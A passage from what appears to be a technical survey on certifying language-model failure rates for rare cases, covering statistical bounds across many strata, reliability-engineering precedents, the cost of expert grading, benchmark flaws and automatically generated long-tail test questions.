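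### Many strata at once

A 95% confidence level allows a 5% chance of a false certificate for each stratum. Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 strata with 299 trials each, and the model's true failure rate is exactly 1% in all of them. About 50 strata will pass by luck, and the assessor will wrongly certify them as below 1%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. For 1,000 strata, δ becomes 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and the zero-failure rule requires 986 trials per stratum, or 986,000 in total. The chance that any certificate is false is then at most 5%.

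Most of that total comes from the number of strata, since the correction only raises the figure per stratum from 299 to 986. A more refined correction would barely lower that figure. If the assessor tests each stratum on its own independent sample, the exact calculation gives 983 trials. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.1% in every stratum, a tenth of the limit, would be certified in only about 373 of the 1,000 strata.

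An assessor who cannot get 986,000 answers graded can certify fewer strata, merge similar ones or accept a higher limit. Merging saves the most grading, but the average for a merged stratum can hide a high failure rate in one of the original strata.

### Simultaneous bounds for overlapping groups

Bonferroni is more wasteful when groups overlap. Answers to questions about women over 65 also count towards the results for women and for people over 65, so chance errors in the three failure rates tend to be correlated. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that uses this correlation. It needs only one set of graded cases and works roughly as follows.

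1. Calculate the observed failure rate of every group.
2. Draw a new set of the same size at random from the graded cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
3. Calculate how far each group's failure rate in the new set differs from its original rate, scale the difference according to the group's size, and record the largest result across all groups.
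4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that the largest result stays below in 95% of the repetitions.
5. Convert that value into a margin of error for each group.

The margins hold for all groups at once because the third step records the worst error across all groups. Failure rates in very small groups fluctuate a lot, so without the scaling, those groups would make every group's margin too wide to be useful.

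The researchers' main example uses prediction intervals meant to contain an unknown value 90% of the time. From 4,000 simulated observations, they calculated lower bounds on how often the intervals were right in each of 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input that runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the intervals were right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. With bounds like these, a single audit of a language model could cover many combinations of language, subject and type of user.

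The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of test cases grows. In simulations with a nominal confidence level of 90%, all the bounds held at once in 82 to 84% of runs with 100 cases and in 88 to 91% of runs with 1,600.

Group size is the bigger problem for the long tail. A group that makes up 0.1% of 4,000 cases has about four, and no statistical method can get a tight bound from four answers. The paper's method also widens the margin further for groups below a chosen share of the data, which was 1% in the main example. By the paper's formula, a group at 0.1% would get a margin about 32 times as wide as its size alone requires. The bootstrap also doesn't work when the model passes every test case, because no resampled set contains a failure and the calculated margin is zero.

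Cherian and Candès offer a less demanding procedure for flagging groups that seem to do badly. It limits only the expected share of flags that are wrong, because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. They applied it to records of 6,781 people from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With the limit set at 10%, the procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for having a rate of false "high-risk" labels at least five percentage points above average. An assessor of a language model could use such flags to decide which strata to sample directly.

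### When one sample can serve many environments

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) studied how much testing any method can save when an assessor wants to estimate a model's failure rate to within ε in each of m environments. They use "environment" to mean a probability distribution of questions, such as one stratum or one hospital's mix of queries.

They proved that, in the worst case, this takes on the order of m/ε² trials, meaning some constant times m/ε². For the proof, they imagine m environments with one question each. The model answers each question as if by tossing a slightly biased coin, and the biases are independent. It takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to tell whether a coin favors success or failure, and tosses of one coin give no information about the others. If the total is much smaller than m/ε², at least one coin gets too few tosses.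 Looking only for the worst environment does not help, because any coin could be the worst.

The 1/ε² part of this result overstates the number of trials needed for good models, because failure rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. A zero-failure test needs only about 3/p trials per stratum. The factor m is harder to avoid. A real model's failure rates on different rare diseases are surely related, since they depend on the same training and general medical knowledge, so the assumption of independent coins may not hold. But to use that relationship, an assessor has to know how strong it is, which is the same difficulty as with the shared evidence in HIP-LLM.

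Environments that overlap are cheaper to test. Suppose 50 hospitals receive the same rare-disease questions in different proportions. An assessor can draw one sample from a shared pool and reweight the answers for each hospital, as in importance sampling. If a question is twice as common at one hospital as in the pool, its answer counts double in that hospital's estimate. Large weights make an estimate unstable, because a few answers then dominate it. For a hospital's mix p and a pool q, the number of trials grows in proportion to the average squared weight:

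1 + χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)² / q(x)

The *χ²-radius*, V, is the largest χ² across the environments when the assessor chooses the best possible pool. Wu and colleagues proved that on the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² trials are enough for all m environments.

If no question is more than twice as common at any hospital as in the pool, 1 + V is at most 2. One sample can then serve all 50 hospitals and, ignoring the logarithm, needs to be only about twice as large as the sample for a single hospital. But if 1,000 strata have no questions in common, the best pool gives each a thousandth of the sample, so 1 + V equals 1,000 and pooling no longer reduces the sample needed. Strata defined by disease or language mostly have no questions in common, so the result helps an assessor far more when many users share one stratum than when there are many strata.

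No method can avoid the logarithm in every case. Wu and colleagues constructed heavily overlapping environments in which estimating every failure rate would also identify which of m possible models is under test. Each answer gives only a little information about which model it is, so the number of trials has to grow with log m. It is still unknown whether V is always the right measure of difficulty, because their matching lower bound needs the extra condition that no environment puts far more weight than the pool on extremely unlikely questions.

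### Why testing cannot certify a whole rule

A developer may want to claim more than a limit on a failure rate, for example that a model adds any two ten-digit numbers correctly or obeys a formal rule on every possible input. Wu and colleagues proved that black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, generally cannot support such a claim.

Their proof compares a program that is correct on every input with one that fails only on a block of consecutive inputs at a random, unknown position. Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 binary digits, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and the block contains 1,001 of them. A tester who tries 275 million inputs has at most about a 25% chance of hitting the block. If the tester misses it, both programs give identical results, so the tester cannot tell 0 failures from 1,001. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because correct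 answers reveal almost nothing about where the block is. Limiting the size of the program doesn't rule out the faulty one either, because it only needs to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

This does not contradict the zero-failure rule. If every input is equally likely, 1,001 failures in 1.1 trillion inputs are a failure rate of about one in a billion, which any realistic statistical certificate would permit. The danger for rare cases is that almost all of someone's actual inputs may fall inside the faulty block, for instance if that block contains all the questions about one disease.

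The theorem might not apply to real models. It assumes that the tester cannot look inside the model, so analyzing the model's internals could do better. It also covers the worst program in a broad class, whereas nobody chose a real model's errors to evade a test. In some classes, errors cannot be rare. Wu and colleagues give the example of *parity functions*, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen digits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. The researchers expect the impossibility result to extend to neural networks, but have not proved it.

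Whether a structural assumption is reasonable depends on the task. A model that has learned the usual method for addition probably makes systematic errors, such as dropping a carry, which show up across many inputs. Obscure facts, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, have much less structure. An assessor who tests a thousand birthdays learns very little about whether the model will get another one right. So the impossibility result is probably most relevant to long lists of unrelated facts, where the assessor must either test every item or settle for a limit on the failure rate.

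### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the same testing problem decades ago, when they began to use software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a first failure to about 114 years.

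They also examined two shortcuts. One is to use *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix faults. For one program, their model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem requires. The same objection applies to a panel of language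 models that vote on an answer, since models with similar training data are likely to lack the same obscure facts.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, a language model that has given 2,995 answers without a failure has about a 50% chance of giving another 2,995 without one.

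These results do not rule out the limits that rare strata usually call for. Even a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956 clean trials, which a language model can run quickly. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach their target in 16 days. They added that a tester must also work out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini also raised this problem in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, arguing that doubts about the oracle mattered more now that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

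### Adding prior evidence

One reply to the 1993 argument is that assessors usually know something about a system before testing it. They may know how it was built or how well it has worked elsewhere, and can express this knowledge as a prior. Littlewood and Strigini had anticipated this reply and thought it would help only modestly. In their example, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. One prior that would support this conclusion already gave the system a 46% chance before the test began.

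A more recent approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*, requires less from the assessor. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction after the test.

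Suppose this assessor observes 1,000 clean trials and wants the probability that the next 1,000 will be clean too. The worst case is the smallest value of

[0.9(1 − x₁)²⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)²⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9(1 − x₁)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)¹⁰⁰⁰]

where x₁ is a failure rate of at most 0.01% and x₂ is a higher one. The minimum is 88%, at x₁ = 0.01% and x₂ ≈ 0.08%. A much higher x₂ would be less damaging, because a model that bad would almost certainly have failed during the test. At 0.08%, the model has a fair chance of surviving the first 1,000 trials and of failing in the next.

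Without the test, the worst case would have been 81%, so most of the assurance comes from the prior. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence in the 0.01% limit, the test raises the worst case from 45% to 75%. The test contributes more in this case, but the conclusion is weaker.

The method is only as good as the evidence for the prior. As possible evidence, Salako and Muhammad mention long successful operation in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. Comparable evidence is seldom available for a language model on a rare stratum, partly because no one can inspect a model's weights as an engineer inspects code. The best source is probably an earlier test of a similar model on the same stratum, given less weight to allow for any changes since. Salako and Muhammad also warn that their formula assumes independent trials, and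 they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably.

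## What can manual audits establish, and where does cost stop them?

A language model can answer the 2,995 questions of a zero-failure test in a few hours, but preparing and grading the test may take people months. They have to decide which rare cases matter, write them as questions, establish the right answers, and grade the model's answers. Some of these steps can be replaced with methods that take less labor, though how well those methods work depends on the subject and on what the assessor wants to claim.

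### Which jobs have substitutes

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) used a substitute for a manual audit to test four models on American federal court cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of court, stratified by year and, for the lower courts, by place. They inserted the cases into templates such as "Who wrote the majority opinion in this case?" and ran more than 800,000 queries, far more than a panel of lawyers could write or grade.

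For nine of the fourteen kinds of question, legal databases already contained the right answer, so a program could grade the responses. On direct questions of this sort, the models answered falsely between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, and they did worse on older and less prominent cases. Those models are now obsolete, but the method would work just as well on current ones.

The other five kinds of question, such as what legal principle a case established, had no recorded answer. For these, the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. They labelled some of the pairs by hand and found GPT-4 about as reliable as people at this task.

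When two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the rate of false answers. Strictly, that share is a lower bound on how often at least one of two answers is false, and the rate for single answers could be half as high. The method can only show that a model is bad. A model that makes the same mistake every time never contradicts itself, so an absence of contradictions cannot support the upper bound on the error rate that a certificate needs.

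Deciding which test cases matter is the hardest job to automate. A program can count how often a disease comes up in a query log, but the count doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. A poor choice of test cases can also hide a failure completely. One of the legal questions asked whether a court case was real, and in the main test every case was. The models did best on this question, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case, as the researchers showed by asking about invented ones. The program had graded the answers correctly, so the failure was hidden only by the selection of cases.

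### What expert graders find, and how long it takes

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) describes an audit that relied much more on people. It covered GPT-4 and three commercial legal research tools that search legal documents before they answer. The researchers took 40 of the 202 questions unchanged from existing sets and wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. They submitted each question by hand and checked the answer and its citations. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

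In one example, a tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on a passage in it describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an earlier decision that the Supreme Court has since overturned. The answer was therefore wrong, although its citation would pass an automatic check that the case exists and still stands. Such answers are not easy for people to grade either. The graders agreed with each other 85.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

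Longer answers take far more time to grade. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business professionals wrote 413 questions based on European cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Six models answered every question, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Each expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question, or 50 minutes per answer. Grading all 413 questions twice would therefore take about 4,130 hours, which is consistent with the researchers' total of more than 4,000.

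An answer solved a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a set of general criteria. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the six models, solved 56.9% of the questions. On a subset of 33 questions, the experts' own answers, graded blind, solved 92.4%. This was what Zhao calls debug testing, so Fable 5's 43% of unsolved questions does not estimate its failure rate in use. The question writers had to keep rewriting each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the requirements.

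The experts often disagreed about individual answers. When they ranked the six answers to a question by preference, the agreement between two experts was 0.34 (Kendall's τ). If there are no ties, this means they ordered a given pair of answers the same way about two-thirds of the time. Rankings based on the checklists agreed somewhat better, at 0.43, so specific requirements seem to help. Averages over many questions were much more stable. The ten harshest graders and the ten most lenient produced almost the same ranking of models.

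The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade all the answers. Its rankings agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. But it scored the best model higher than the experts did, and the weakest model lower. Mistral Large met 27.2% of the checklist requirements by DeepSeek's grading and 37.8% by the experts'. Such errors matter much more for a certificate than for a ranking, because a certificate depends on the failure rate itself.

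### Errors that automated scoring missed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark rather than a model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests hidden from the model. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

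They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

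Because the engineers reviewed only problems that a strong model often failed, the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362. Even if none of those has a flaw, 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems could account for much of what the best models still got wrong. The engineers would also have missed most tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, because those would mostly turn up among the problems that models pass.

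When OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024, three experts had independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems for such flaws, but the 82 faulty ones still got through. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

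### The cost in hours

Suppose a specialist needs 15 minutes to grade an answer about a rare disease. The table shows the hours of grading needed for 95% confidence in each stratum if the model has no failures. The last column instead uses Arnal and colleagues' pace, with two graders each spending 50 minutes on every answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Answers per stratum | Hours for one stratum | Hours for 100 strata | Hours for 100 strata at the slower pace |
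|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 18.5 | 1,850 | 12,333 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 | 7,475 | 49,833 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 | 74,875 | 499,167 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 74,875 hours is about 42 years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost about $7.5 million, which a few of the largest developers could afford but most hospitals could not. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that all 100 certificates are true would need about two and a half times as many answers.

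These figures cover only the grading for one version of one model. The questions and reference answers can be reused if they stay secret, but the grading has to start over with each new version. Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to the experts who did the original grading. A different panel would produce somewhat different scores, so they could not simply add its results to the old ones, and they expect that adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study. They also based the experts' pay on early-career salaries, and senior specialists would cost more.

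### Scarce experts and disagreement

For some subjects, the experts are not available at any price, and Badhe and colleagues call human review of the long tail "inherently unscalable" for that reason. Suppose only three specialists know a disease well, and each can spare 100 hours a year. Grading 2,995 answers once would take them two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The 74 answers needed for a 4% limit would take each specialist less than 19 hours, even if all three graded every answer.

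Grading errors also matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a grader wrongly marks one correct answer in 1,000 as a failure, a model that makes no mistakes has only a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-answer test, but a 93% chance of passing the 74-answer test. A second expert can remove many of these false alarms at little cost by checking only the answers the first expert marked as failures. Finding failures the first expert missed costs more, because someone has to reread every answer. If graders miss half of all failures, a certified limit of 0.1% is really a limit of 0.2%.

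When experts disagree because a question has no settled answer, adding graders doesn't help. Grill (2024) points out in *Constructing Capabilities* that test-set makers often ignore such disagreements or treat the majority view as the truth. A written standard, such as the treatment guideline in the specimen certificate, gives graders something definite to apply. But the certificate then covers agreement with the guideline, and what the guideline recommends may differ from good treatment for an unusual patient.

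### The source for the claim about costly audits

Grill's essay is also the only source that Badhe and colleagues cite for their claim that no standard method can replace costly manual audits. In it, Grill critiques how AI companies test and advertise their products, drawing on earlier research and public material such as news articles. Grill did not carry out an audit, compare certification methods or estimate their costs.

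The essay comes closest to the point about cost when it calls independent, critical testing "resource-intensive" and says it requires infrastructure and access. It also argues that as uncommon errors become rarer, they may become harder to detect and less expected, and so do more harm. This is plausible, and the sample sizes in the table support the part about detection, but Grill offers no measurements. The essay also warns against a universal testing standard because companies might capture it, so it is an odd source for a complaint that no standard method exists.

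The claim about cost is still right, and Arnal and colleagues' 4,000 hours are much better evidence for it. The claim that standardised methods are lacking also seems right in a narrow sense, because the University of Illinois group's certificates are a usable method but not an agreed standard.

An assessor who can pay for a manual audit will not necessarily get a certificate from it, and none of the audits described here produced one. A certificate needs a random sample from an operational profile, but the questions in *Hallucination-Free?* and those of Arnal and colleagues were not sampled that way. The SWE-bench engineers examined the test itself rather than a model.

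### How small an expert sample can be

Many useful conclusions need far fewer than 2,995 graded answers. If a model fails 10 of 20 randomly chosen questions, its failure rate is above 30% at 95% confidence, and a specialist can grade those 20 answers in five hours. Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next one in their ranking, at a significance level of 1%. Assessors can also use a few hundred expert grades to measure and correct the errors of an automated judge, which then grades the rest.

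Small samples are best at finding faults when reviewers know where to look. The SWE-bench engineers reviewed little more than a quarter of the problems, chosen because o3 had repeatedly failed them, and found enough faults for OpenAI to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. But because those problems were not a random sample, the review cannot show that the rest of the benchmark is sound. An assessor therefore needs two small samples: a targeted one to look for mistakes in the questions and the oracle, and a random one to estimate the failure rate.

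The strongest reason to keep experts involved is that several of the errors described above did not look like errors in the automated results. The models' "yes" answers about real cases were correct, the link to *Reynolds* led to a real decision, and the SWE-bench tests ran as written. It took someone who knew the subject to notice that these results were misleading. OpenAI now favours tests such as its own GDPVal, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

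An assessor can afford to have experts do all four jobs when the limit is a few per cent on one important stratum. If the limit is 0.1%, or there are hundreds of strata, programs will have to write most of the questions and grade most of the answers, though experts can still choose the strata, approve the reference answers and check a sample of the grades.

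## Can tests for rare cases be generated automatically?

When a database contains the rare facts, a program can turn them into thousands of test questions with very little effort. But some of those questions will be faulty, and no database covers many kinds of rare case. Existing generators differ mainly in where they get the right answers.

### Questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (The Hospital, location, New York City). To test rare facts, a program selects triples about rare subjects and turns each subject and relation into a question whose answer is the object.

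Sun and colleagues used templates, which are ready-made questions with a blank for the subject. They discarded relations that make poor questions, such as those whose answers change over time or are pictures. They then wrote 30 templates for films, books and academic publications, and proofread another 393 that ChatGPT had drafted for general knowledge. The templates produced an average of 43 questions each. One question asks who wrote *Choke* (published in 1996). The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title and would also have been a correct answer if the question had omitted the year.

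Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, had GPT-3 write each question separately. They gave it the whole triple (subject, relation and answer) because the answer often makes the relation clearer. Given only "David Peel Yates" and "conflict", GPT-3 wrote a question about what conflict he was involved in. When the prompt also included "World War II", it wrote one about what conflict he served in. They still had to check all the relations by hand and remove unsuitable ones, such as "family name", which leads to questions like "What is the family name of Barack Obama?".

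One test uses two sets of 27,691 questions. The first set is about entities with 15 to 100 facts in the Wikidata graph, and the second is about entities with fewer than three. Both sets contain the same number of questions for each relation. Otherwise, one set might have had more questions about which side of the road a country drives on, which has two possible answers, while the other had more about people's children, for which Wikidata has about 800,000 possible answers.

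GPT-3 scored 26.5% on the first set and 22.1% on the rarer one. The researchers examined 100 of the answers marked wrong in the rarer set and found that only 45 were plainly wrong. Another 19 were more or less specific than the recorded answer (South Korea instead of Seoul, for example), nine were correct but worded differently, and three gave a different valid answer. Twelve came from questions that did not match the triple, and the other 12 had various causes, such as ambiguous triples. If those 100 are typical, GPT-3 was plainly wrong on only about 35% of the rarer set, and a certificate based on the recorded failure rate of 78% would greatly overstate its plain errors.

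### Famous names replaced with obscure ones

Many real requests need some reasoning as well as recall of single facts. Toroghi and colleagues built CoLoTa from questions and claims of this kind in two existing datasets. Two annotators independently confirmed that Wikidata contained the facts needed for each item. The researchers then searched Wikidata for entities similar to the famous one in the original item, randomly picked one with far fewer triples, and rewrote the item around it. For example, a question about whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama could have met while both were president became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members.

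Accuracy fell by 15 to 27 percentage points on the questions and by 20 to 42 points on the claims, depending on the model and prompt. People did most of the work on all 3,300 items, although a program could easily search for similar entities. It is harder to automate judging whether a question still makes sense after the swap, or whether "president" must change to "council member".

### Unusual but valid statements

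*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) presents LINK, a test generator that gets its facts from a language model instead of a database. Each test item has a premise and a conclusion, and the model being tested must judge whether the conclusion follows. LINK works in five steps.

1. A person writes a rule with blanks, for example: if someone is allergic to A, Z is a type of A, and Z is an ingredient in dish B, then that person cannot eat B.
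2. A language model suggests up to 200 values for one blank. If Z is butter, one suggestion for B is saag chicken.
3. A second model removes values that are false or of the wrong type.
4. A third model estimates how probable each resulting sentence is, and LINK keeps the less probable ones.
5. LINK moves to the next blank and repeats the process until the statement is complete.

Researchers used 417 rules to produce 54,000 improbable statements and 54,000 probable ones for comparison. GPT-4 scored 21% lower, in relative terms, on the improbable statements. People did about equally well on both, so the improbable statements were probably not just more confusing.

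Filling one blank at a time was essential. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a whole rule and asked for "less frequent terms", its statements were no less probable than those it wrote without that request. Ten versions of the instruction produced similar results. Newer models may do better, but anyone using them to write rare cases should check that the cases are rare.

LINK is a poor source of questions about facts that models don't know. To avoid invented facts, the researchers excluded rules that require knowledge a language model is unlikely to have, such as the height of a particular tree. LINK can still combine familiar facts in unusual ways, but an improbable sentence may not describe a rare case. One published example concludes that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir. Hepatitis is common, and the conclusion is medically wrong because sofosbuvir treats hepatitis C, not every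 form of the disease.

### Lists of possible failures

Some rare cases are unusual situations rather than obscure facts. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeAudit, which generates tests for *agents*, language models that act through tools such as email. For each environment (a simulated set of tools and data), a language model describes 25 ways a task could go wrong, then writes 20 test cases for each. In one such failure, a user asks the agent to forward the third-quarter accounts to the billing head. The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends confidential documents to the contractor.

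The researchers used these cases to check the coverage of three existing safety benchmarks. A language model turned each benchmark case into a safety rule that would have prevented the failure. Removing redundant rules, partly by hand, left 7 to 20 per environment. The researchers added these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and counted a generated case as uncovered if the agent still acted unsafely once all the rules were in place. In one email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 56.4% of SafeAudit's cases were uncovered, compared with 31.8% of the cases produced by simply asking a language model to write unsafe scenarios.

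The uncovered rate depends on more than the benchmark's coverage. In the same email environment, it was 45% for Qwen3-32B and only 9.8% for GPT-5. The prompt also told SafeAudit's generator to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which pushes the rate up. The automated judge correctly labelled actions as safe or unsafe 91.5% of the time, so judging errors could account for much of a rate near 10%.

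Chen and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. They report that the uncovered rate rose as they went from 10 cases to 100 and then levelled off, and they interpret this as progress towards broader coverage. The trend is weak evidence for that, because adding cases raises a percentage only if the later cases happen to be harder.

The second, more useful analysis sorts cases by how the error arises (five categories, such as ambiguous or outdated information), the stage of the task at which it occurs (four categories), and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were of a type absent from the benchmark. An assessor could make a similar grid for rare diseases, with columns for diagnosis, treatment and drug interactions, and look for empty cells. The grid would not reveal a category that nobody had thought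 of.

SafeAudit generates its cases without using the agent's results, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a feedback loop. *Adaptive* generators already have one. For example, AutoBencher has a language model propose topics and write questions from reference documents that the tested model cannot see. It then uses the tested model's scores to choose harder topics.

### Faulty items

Draetta and colleagues are among the few who have measured how often source data is faulty. Their benchmark tests whether a model can turn a set of Wikidata facts into sentences. Nine volunteers wrote and cross-checked the reference sentences for part of the benchmark, and they could reject any set of facts that seemed wrong or incomplete. The table compares this benchmark with the other generated tests.

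| Test | Items | Work by people | Faulty items | Scores on rarer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 18,171 | Wrote or proofread 423 templates | Not reported | GPT-4: 19.0%, against 40.3% on the head |
| Kumar and colleagues | 55,382 | Screened relations, examined 100 errors | 12% of the errors examined | GPT-3: 22.1%, against 26.5% on less rare entities |
| Toroghi and colleagues | 3,300 | Selected, rewrote and annotated the items | Not reported | 15 to 42 points lower |
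| *In Search of the Long-Tail* | 108,000 | Wrote 417 rules, checked 4,000 statements | 16% of those checked | GPT-4: 21% lower (relative) |
| Draetta and colleagues | 1,845 | Wrote sentences for 689 sets of facts | 73 of 689 (10.6%) | Mixed |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 per environment | Reviewed the safety rules | Not reported | No common cases for comparison |

These rates are not directly comparable. Kumar and colleagues looked only at answers marked wrong, so their 12% is not the share of bad questions in the whole set. LINK's 16% is based on a majority vote of three crowdworkers on each statement, and crowdworkers could easily miss a medical error like the one about sofosbuvir. SafeAudit rejected cases that were not in the required format, but a correctly formatted case can still be unrealistic.

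Error rates of 10 to 16% in the reference answers would be too high for certification. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will appear to fail about 10% of the time, and an assessor could almost never certify that its failure rate is below 4%. Even if 1% are wrong, that model has only a 48% chance of passing the 74-question test for the 4% limit, which allows no failures.

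As with grading errors, the fix that takes the least work is to have an expert review only the apparent failures. This misses any question where the model's answer and the reference answer contain the same mistake, which is most likely when the tested model, or a closely related one, also wrote the question. An assessor should therefore also have experts check a random sample of all the items. If they find no faults in 299 items, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set are faulty. At 15 minutes per item, this takes about 75 hours. Unlike grading, the check does not have to be repeated for each new version of the model, as long as the facts stay the same.

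### Do the measures of rarity agree?

Test generators tend to use whatever measure of rarity is convenient. Zhang and colleagues chose entities by monthly Wikipedia page views, but EntityQuestions, one of the question sets they used to test their retriever, uses the number of links to an entity's Wikipedia page. Kumar and colleagues counted Wikidata triples, as did Toroghi and colleagues, and LINK used the probability a language model assigns to a sentence.

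If the training text is public, an assessor can count how often a phrase occurs in it. Infini-gram, a search index, does this for any phrase in open collections with trillions of words. The counts still need interpretation because names are ambiguous. Wikidata has separate entries for the central figure of Christianity and for two films called *Jesus*, but a phrase count combines mentions of all three.

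There is little evidence on how well these measures agree. Sun and colleagues often found that entities with more recorded facts were more popular with users, but they did not report how strong the relationship was. The measures also clearly disagree in some cases. Virginia Raggi is listed as an obscure entity in CoLoTa, although she is a former mayor of Rome. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a search system found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 54.5% of questions about entities with fewer than three facts, compared with 50.5% for those with 15 to 100. Evidently, an entity with few recorded facts is not always hard to find in Wikipedia.

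A model's own uncertainty is no more dependable. When Draetta and colleagues had models put Wikidata facts into sentences, the larger Llama and Qwen models were less certain of their wording for rare entities, as expected, but the larger Gemma model was more certain. So a stratum chosen because one model is unsure about it may not be a weak spot for another.

The cut-offs vary even more than the measures. Zhang and colleagues generated about 86,000 question-and-answer pairs to train a retriever for PopQA, and counted any subject with fewer than a million page views a month as long-tail. Very few Wikipedia pages get that many views, so the rule excluded almost no subjects. In their results, however, they classed entities with a frequency above 10,000 as frequent.

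When a developer keeps its training data secret, counts from an open collection are a reasonable substitute, since most developers draw heavily on the same public web. But a certificate does not require training counts, because its bound is valid for any clearly defined stratum that the assessor can sample at random, such as questions about diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 2,000. A poor proxy for training frequency matters mainly when the assessor chooses which strata to test, because it may lead to the wrong choices and leave the model's real weaknesses untested.

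### Thin records and missing databases

Databases contain few facts about rare entities, and few people are likely to notice when one of those facts is wrong. A common remedy is to keep only facts that a text supports. Zhang and colleagues ran a keyword search for each generated question and kept the question only if the recorded answer appeared in the first 1,000 passages. LLMCert-C similarly requires a supporting sentence.

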